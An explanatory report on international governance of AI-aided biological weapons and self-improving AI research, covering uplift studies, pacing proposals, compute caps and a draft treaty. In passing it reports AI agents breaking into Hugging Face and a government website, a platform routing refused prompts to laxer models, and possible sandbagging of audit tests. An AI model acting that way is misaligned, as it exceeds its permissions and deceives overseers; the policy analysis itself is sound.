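# International governance of catastrophic AI risks: what institutions could do about biological weapons and self-improving systems

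## The two risks and why they cross borders

International governance of AI consists of the treaties, agencies, shared standards and informal understandings through which governments try to manage AI together. Part of it concerns catastrophic risks, meaning harms that could kill very large numbers of people or leave people unable to control the systems they have built. Two of those risks cross borders in different ways. One is that AI helps somebody make a biological weapon. The other is that AI systems take over the research that makes the next systems more capable, and speed it up until testing and human supervision fall behind. This second process is called self-improvement, or automated AI research.

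Both risks depend on frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Building one takes a great deal of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Governments like compute as a yardstick because developers can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but it becomes less reliable as efficiency improves. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models by publishing the trained parameters, after which anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

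### The biological route

To carry out a biological attack, somebody must want to cause mass harm, know what to make and how, get materials and equipment, have the laboratory skill to make the procedure work, and release the result so that it infects people. Any step can fail, and the chances of success at each step multiply. A person with the intent and an even chance at each of the other four steps would succeed about 6% of the time. AI is a worry because if it doubles the chance of success at one weak step, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

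A chatbot can help most with knowledge, by gathering scattered literature, explaining it and turning it into a plan. It can help somewhat with skill, by suggesting why an experiment failed. It can also tell a user which materials to order, but it cannot supply them. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher whom Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* cites from Australian radio and television coverage, distinguishes having a recipe from being able to carry it out. According to the same article, the equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars. David Heslop, a public health researcher also cited there, says a model might help with release too, by helping a malicious user plan how to spread an agent.

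Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with other sources such as the internet. Uplift is large for tasks done on a computer. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) answered 4.16 times as accurately as novices without them. Nine in ten participants had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

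Laboratory work is a harder test of whether AI helps novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

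Nine successes in total are too few to show much except an enormous effect, so some readers were wrong to take this result as proof that hands-on skill protects us. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculate that the actual trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be, because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory.

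Why the novices struggled matters more for policy than the headline figure. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had both the right DNA fragments and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished the task. The trial had originally counted 56 people as having asked for the right fragments, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle, since only 12 finished. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

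That figure probably overstates the novices' ability a little, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, choosing fragments is a computer task, and the models often gave bad advice on it. Better models can remove that obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but not yet that people following it would do better in a laboratory.

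In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that people pick up only by doing, covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They also claim that the simplest paths to misuse require only the basic skills. Their case depends heavily on this claim, which nobody can test openly. The trial lends some support to the rest of their argument, since 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task the organizers had expected to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge.

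Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, took a position between the camps in its 2026 assessments. It judged that its models had reached its threshold for help with known biological weapons but not its threshold for help with novel ones. The company set both thresholds and assessed the models itself. Models may also get closer to the second threshold as general models begin to do the work of specialized biological AI models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes one such case.

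Evidence from real users is sparse and does not involve novices. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, summarized in Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, described five cases, including work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not say that they meant harm. In the bird flu case, its filters had kept the researcher on weaker models, and the company judged the uplift limited. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of some concern in one 30-day period. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, cited in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, thinks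 AI amplifies such users' expertise instead of replacing it. Experts cited in the same article regard organizations that already have laboratories as the more immediate danger.

The skeptics have a fair case. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* notes that quite a few scientists think present safeguards are enough, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. It seems that AI gave beginners modest help in 2025 and probably gives them more now, but that nobody has measured how much more.

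### AI that speeds up AI research

AI self-improvement happens in stages, as models take over more of the research that produces their successors. They begin by writing code to a researcher's specification, then run experiments and interpret the results, and later lead the research by choosing which experiments to run. A model that does this work well speeds up the development of its successor, which does the work better and speeds up development further.

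Rapid self-improvement is dangerous because it gives developers less time to test a model before the next one arrives, and legislatures less time to react. A model that has acquired aims its makers did not intend may also be the one building the next model. Supervision is already imperfect. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory outside testing of large models for automated research, which he says could accelerate three other dangers on his list: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

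Most of the evidence about how far this has gone comes from the developers. The best-known figure is Anthropic's statement, reported by The Next Web, that Claude writes 80% of its own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must rerun a published paper's analysis and reproduce its results. AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic has also compared its models' choice of the next research step with a human researcher's. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. In September, Anthropic published an index of its own research in which Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

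Yet Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. At first sight this clashes with its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer, as gentic.news relays it, was about four times as much output with the newest model. The two can both be true. If writing code takes half the time of a project, then making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed, and the remaining half becomes the limit. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has met it already: human review of the code is now the bottleneck, according to The Next Web. (Staff may also overrate their own output, which would narrow the gap further.)

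Whether the loop can feed itself is a question for economics, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give it a precise form. Call the efficiency of AI algorithms A: the less training compute it takes to reach a given capability, the higher A is. Call the capabilities of the models C. Then measure each influence as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra researchers or chips, when

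(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of C on new discoveries × effect of A on C) > 1.

The first term measures how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In most industries it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the AI loop, in which better algorithms make better models, which then find better algorithms. If the sum of the two terms stays below one, a burst of progress dies out. So even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against an older tradition that assumed it would.

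They put the threshold at a 15% gain in AI research productivity for each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of what models can do. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That figure has been rising, and they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. The gap between 9% and 15% is too small, and both numbers are too uncertain, for a government to treat it as a margin of safety.

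There are good reasons why the loop might still stall. Research may run short of human judgment, computing power for experiments, or data. Models might also get better at optimizing AI research without getting better at much else. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and places itself in a middle scenario where people keep setting the direction. Outsiders cannot easily check that. Biology has at least one randomized trial, but here the companies hold the figures that would settle the question, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like published.

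### Where national rules run out

A country can do a lot alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the leading developers in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between rival answers, as Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, followed by Alibaba and DeepSeek. A single US law could bind the first four. Amodei proposes this kind of national control, which would let the US government block a dangerous model much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

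Such a law cannot control three things. The most obvious is the spread of pathogens across borders, which leaves a country that polices its own laboratories perfectly still exposed to an attacker working in a country where nobody checks them.

AI models are also available across borders. In a small test, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples to several systems. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, including the open-weight ones, and a specialist graded two answers from Chinese open-weight models above the one from Anthropic's earlier Opus 5. One harmless question with one grader proves little about weapons, but it does show that a user refused by one company can ask another model for a few cents. The same thing happened with a request that did cause concern in one of Anthropic's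 five cases. Business Standard reports that an intermediary platform, which was getting around Anthropic's regional restrictions, passed prompts that Claude rejected to models with laxer safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

The last gap is competitive, because a developer that slows down alone may be overtaken. On Arena, first-placed Anthropic led sixth-placed DeepSeek by 79 points, which means that voters would prefer the leader's answer only about 61 times in 100. Votes on chat answers are a poor measure of research ability, but the gap is small enough to make any leader nervous about pausing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wants a global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development that others can verify, rather than a pause by one laboratory. The reasoning holds even if offering to stop only when everybody else stops demands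 little of a company. Any serious agreement needs verification, which means checking whether parties keep their commitments, and enforcement, which is what follows when a party breaks them.

### Many small actors and a few large ones

People often discuss the two risks together, as if one treaty or one agency could deal with both. They are different problems.

Many people and groups could misuse biology, and most are unknown to any government until they act, so nobody can negotiate with them. Governments can control what they all need, such as materials and access to capable models, but must do so nearly everywhere because an attacker will look for the laxest supplier. National police and licensing bodies then do most of the enforcement, against individuals and firms. For an international agreement, near-universal membership therefore matters more than intrusive inspection.

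A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are racing to automate AI research. They need vast amounts of computing power and are hard to hide. The difficulty is trust, since each might slow down if it could be sure that its rivals had too. An agreement among so few parties could work, but only with checks strong enough to convince each company that the others were complying, and states would have to enforce it on one another.

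Biology has large actors too, so the division is not perfectly clean. According to one policy analysis, summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state program, which has to be deterred. Open weights also connect the two problems. When one of the few large developers publishes a capable model, it equips all the small actors at once, including those in countries that had no say in the release.

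## Choosing what an agreement would forbid or limit

Anyone drafting an agreement on either risk would first have to decide what it prohibits. Proposals range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require honest governments to change almost nothing, to a worldwide halt to development toward superintelligence, which would stop much of what the leading companies now do. Nearly all the demanding proposals address self-improvement.

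### Weapons bans and safety tests

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced biological weapons, so a member that made one with AI's help would be violating the treaty. A new ban would add something only if it also bound developers. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched in September 2025, give an example of such a rule, which would forbid anyone to deploy an AI system that helps develop weapons of mass destruction.

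"Facilitates" is hard to define because somebody has to decide how much help is too much, and test scores do not settle that question. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, relay the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He would prefer tests that could persuade a skeptical politician, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with AI. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came fairly close to that design but was too small to be conclusive, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

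Developers would have to do more under an agreement that requires common safety tests before release. A company cannot release a powerful model until outsiders have tested it, and a breach is easy to recognize because the release is public. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha writes that Amodei supports mandatory tests because he thinks some risks are now specific enough to test for, and that governments can regulate what they can test.

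An agreement that requires tests must also say what happens when a model fails one. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities and resume only when they reach safety thresholds. In the mildest version, the pause is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In a stricter version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

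Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who train a model above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, their information security and their governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Because the threshold only determines which models are audited, setting it too low would lead to unnecessary audits of harmless models but would not ban them.

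The tests are the weak part, because small changes to a prompt can shift a model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute says that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would therefore require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Who carries the burden of proof determines what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

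Tests before release also miss any model that a company keeps to itself. This gap is serious for self-improvement, which happens inside the company, but tolerable for biology, where the worry is mostly about what outsiders can do with a model.

### Red lines

A red line forbids a capability or use outright. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, produced an early set of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. According to the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the signatories wanted both domestic regulation and international collaboration to enforce them. One line covers AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves without human oversight.

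The Global Call asks governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and loss of control more likely. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The organizers endorse no particular list of red lines, but their examples include AI control of nuclear launches, uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

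The campaign for red lines has produced little so far. As of mid-2026, the organizers report conversations with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but no agreed text. They had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, but they report only a workshop there. The petition demands working red lines by the end of 2026, while the organizers' own roadmap foresees only a UN resolution or a ministerial statement to start negotiations by then.

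Red lines are easiest to agree on where nobody wants to cross them. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, and neither gave up anything it wanted. AI companies do want self-improving systems, so the wording of a red line on self-improvement has to constrain them. The Global Call's example would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. A manager could approve a year of automated research with one signature. Anthropic, where Claude leads a quarter of the research under human supervision, would presumably comply with this red line today.

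### Limits on self-improvement

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They write that AI could make the future dramatically better but might not, that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed things up. They say society may need the option of buying time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The statement sets no limit on AI development, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that endorses it, stresses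 that the signatories are asking for preparation and not for a change of pace now.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

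OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not limit self-improvement, because a company could still use an unreleased model to develop its successor.

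In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation. Amodei presents its five elements as a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi considers even the standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry woefully inadequate.

An agreement that limits the rate of AI progress has to specify how to measure it. The share of research that AI leads would be a poor measure for a treaty, although it is intuitive and Anthropic already publishes it. Each company would decide what counts as leading, as Anthropic does now, and a company near the limit could have a person sign off on each plan that a model proposed, then record the work as led by humans. AI could also lead a high share of research without speeding it up much, as Anthropic's own figures suggest.

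A limit on the measured speed-up in AI progress would address the danger more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that auditors score unreleased models on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could cheat by training its models to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on such tasks to reveal what it can do, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of cheating. A bigger problem is that a change of pace shows up only over several models, by which time the acceleration has already happened. Auditors would also have to separate the effect of AIs doing research from the effect of buying more chips.

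Research compute is easier to count. In AI Futures Project's example, each company must spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code it publishes, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Publication spares the auditors from judging what counts as safety research, because a company that slipped other work into that share would pay for it and then hand the results to its rivals. (The group still assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would.)

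A company could get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of what customers do, so the group would forbid both. The company could also produce training data in advance and store it. Limiting research to a fixed percentage of chips would also allow more research as the stock of chips grew.

The group also suggests an age limit: companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit has a political advantage because people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast can accept it. If they are right, the older models will be nearly as good, and companies will lose little by using them. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and a request for help with code can look much the same whether the code is for a new model or a payroll system.

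AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance at, say, 1% a month. For comparison, US aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies at 1% a month each would reach a combined risk of 40% in about seventeen months. That would be an improvement in the group's illustration, where the risk without any restraint is 75%. Such a cap would reward companies for building safer systems as well as for waiting. But it would depend entirely on the assessors' opinions, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

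For an agreement between rivals, research compute looks the most workable of these units, since inspectors can count it without first agreeing on what a model can do. The age limit would be a useful addition because it has the most effect when progress is fast, whereas a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time early, when capabilities are lower and the time is less valuable.

### Caps on training compute

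Under a cap on training compute, governments forbid anyone from training a model with more than a set number of operations, whatever the purpose. Compute is easier to police than ideas because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers.

Scholefield and colleagues collect the thresholds at which various treaty proposals would start to impose controls. Miotti and Wasil chose 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Some proposals add a second, higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and Bilge would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposers broadly agree about the danger, but the lowest and highest of their initial thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, and nobody knows which scale is dangerous.

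Even a well-chosen cap gets weaker every year, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts r at about 3, a historical trend taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That average includes sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of progress at once. AI that does AI research could also raise the rate. The table therefore adds two assumed faster rates. It starts from a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

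| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time to train on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 2.2 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about 7 months |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP | about 4 weeks |

The last column uses Scher and colleagues' calculation that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At today's algorithmic efficiency, the same result would take about 1,000 times as many operations, or twenty years on those chips.

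To keep blocking the same capability, governments would have to cut the compute cap to a ninth of its level within two years at the slowest rate, and to a 256th at the fastest. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. That might be often enough if the compute needed for the capability falls threefold a year, but at the fastest rate it would fall sixteenfold between annual meetings. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, favor revising the threshold every couple of months. A large treaty could do that only if its members let a technical body change the number.

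Developers can also make a finished model more capable by training it further or by letting it compute for longer on each question, and experts disagree about whether a threshold should count the computation used for either. A deeper problem is that efficiency would probably improve fastest once AI took over the research, so a cap on its own would fail in the situation that worries people most.

### A halt on the way to superintelligence

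In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it.

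Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a fifteen-article treaty of the kind this would require. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

Article I obliges each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Article III creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency, its head can change the thresholds for thirty days without waiting for the council.

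The training limits are in Article IV:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must open their code and data to the technical body, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

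Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more compute than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, and the technical body could permit training runs above the limit for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The next three articles deal with chips. Article V gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Article VI has inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and almost entirely rules out sales to countries outside the agreement. Under Article VII, inspectors continuously monitor what the chips are doing, and owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor.

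Article VIII restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers train it outside monitored facilities, or produce better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but think they are unavoidable, for the reason in the table above. Article IX makes each country police its own researchers and allows American and Chinese officials to interview them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers.

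Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. However, as drafted, every challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Their intelligence agencies would have to make up for the blocked inspections.

Under Article XI, an accused country has five days to explain itself, and the council can then call for sanctions or demand that it give up hardware. Article XII goes much further than most treaties. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any party may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort, and the other parties agree not to retaliate. Article XIII lets the technical body test permitted models to see whether the thresholds still make sense.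 Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement by consensus and requires a review conference every three years. The agreement has no end date, and under Article XV a country must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving.

This draft closes more loopholes than any of the milder proposals, but one of its assumptions is already out of date. It controls training tightly and leaves people fairly free to run existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can already automate a substantial part of AI development, governments must also control its use, by more invasive means. Anthropic's index of its own research suggests that models have since reached that point, or nearly. Under a halt agreed now, governments would have to supervise what existing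 models do, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

### The case against limits

Limits on AI could delay medical cures. Amodei, who favors slowing down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to a great many deaths. Scher and colleagues reply that their draft agreement would not restrict existing models or most specialized medical AI, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology.

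Whether that reply works depends on the 10% estimate, which comes from expert opinion because nobody can measure the risk. In one survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a million should oppose a halt, as should one who thinks the danger is real but that a delay would not reduce it. Even supporters disagree on how much time they need. Amodei speaks of a year or two, while Scher and colleagues say five years might not be enough.

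Critics can also argue that thresholds are premature. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so a ban at that level would forbid many harmless models. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and that governments can raise a limit later but cannot undo a disaster. That is a good argument for starting with a low limit, but it gives less reason to expect that the limit will ever rise, since under their draft either the United States or China could block the change.

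Cheating would also bring a much larger advantage in self-improvement than in biological weapons, because a developer that secretly automates its research gains a lead that may keep growing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although all would be better off cooperating. Scher and colleagues concede much of this, and they want inspections and worldwide enforcement because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. AI Futures Project is more hopeful about acting alone. It argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. This would work only as long as Chinese companies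 depend on American models.

Some critics favor regulation but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not want the industry to police itself. A slowdown might benefit whoever is ahead, which is a reason to have governments set the limit and outsiders check it.

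The United States and China, the governments that matter most, have shown little interest in a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country during the slowdown so that it cannot overtake the United States.

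## Choosing the members and the kind of institution

A limit binds only the countries that accept it, so the drafters of an agreement must next decide which countries to invite. They must also decide what powers to give the institution that administers the agreement. These choices affect each other, because governments will join a discussion group with almost anyone but care a great deal about who inspects their companies.

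### Two powers, a coalition, the G20 or everyone

New members slow an agreement down mostly when each of them can block it. Suppose every government has a 95% chance of accepting a given text, they decide independently, and all of them must agree. Two governments would agree 90% of the time, the 21 members of the G20 about 34% of the time, and the 193 members of the United Nations about once in 20,000 attempts. Real governments copy their allies and trade favors, so they agree more often than this, but vetoes are still a bigger concern for a drafter than the number of members. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has nearly every country as a member and can still set aviation safety standards, because adopting them takes only a two-thirds vote of its council.

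The smallest agreement that could slow self-improvement would be between the United States and China, the pair around which Scher and colleagues build their treaty. The two governments have a little to build on, since they have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi, visiting Washington in September, said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Adding another member takes time and gives another government a chance to learn secrets, so each one should bring something the pair lacks. The Netherlands and Taiwan would, because Dutch machines print the most advanced chips and Taiwanese factories make most of them, though the two powers need those countries' export laws more than their votes. A two-power deal would do much less about biological weapons, where near-universal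 membership matters most.

A coalition can start without the countries that have doubts about joining. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that clubs such as the G7 can often settle policy faster because their members already roughly agree. The drawback is that the countries that disagree remain outside the club. To influence outsiders, its members must control something that outsiders want, such as a large market or the supply of chips.

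Two coalitions formed in 2026. Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI in September, and more than twenty countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to NTB's *Burnham*. China leads the other coalition. On July 16, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but not the United States. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries.

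Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the new body a response to the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO's declared aims are cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", so it is a coordinating body, not an inspectorate. It could help prevent biological misuse if it spread good practice among countries that run Chinese open-weight models. It cannot slow AI self-improvement in the United States, and its declared aims give the other 28 members no way to slow it in China.

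The United States and China both belong to the G20, along with India, Brazil and the European Union. But the G20 has no permanent staff, and it works by consensus, so either power can block any sentence it dislikes. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" between the United States, Europe, China, India and Brazil, and NTB reports that he wants the G20 to agree on global principles and standards. The plan has few details so far. When a member of parliament asked which aspects of AI security Britain would put first, a Foreign Office minister replied on November 27 that the government would publish its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 can probably deliver no more than a set of principles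 while the United States opposes a global body, but principles signed by both powers would be more useful than a detailed treaty that neither had signed.

Only the United Nations includes every country. That is an advantage for governing biological risks, and countries without a frontier AI company have a fair claim to take part. Australia's prime minister, for example, said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into one of his government's websites and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The drawback of such broad membership depends on which UN body acts. The General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. The Security Council can bind every member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

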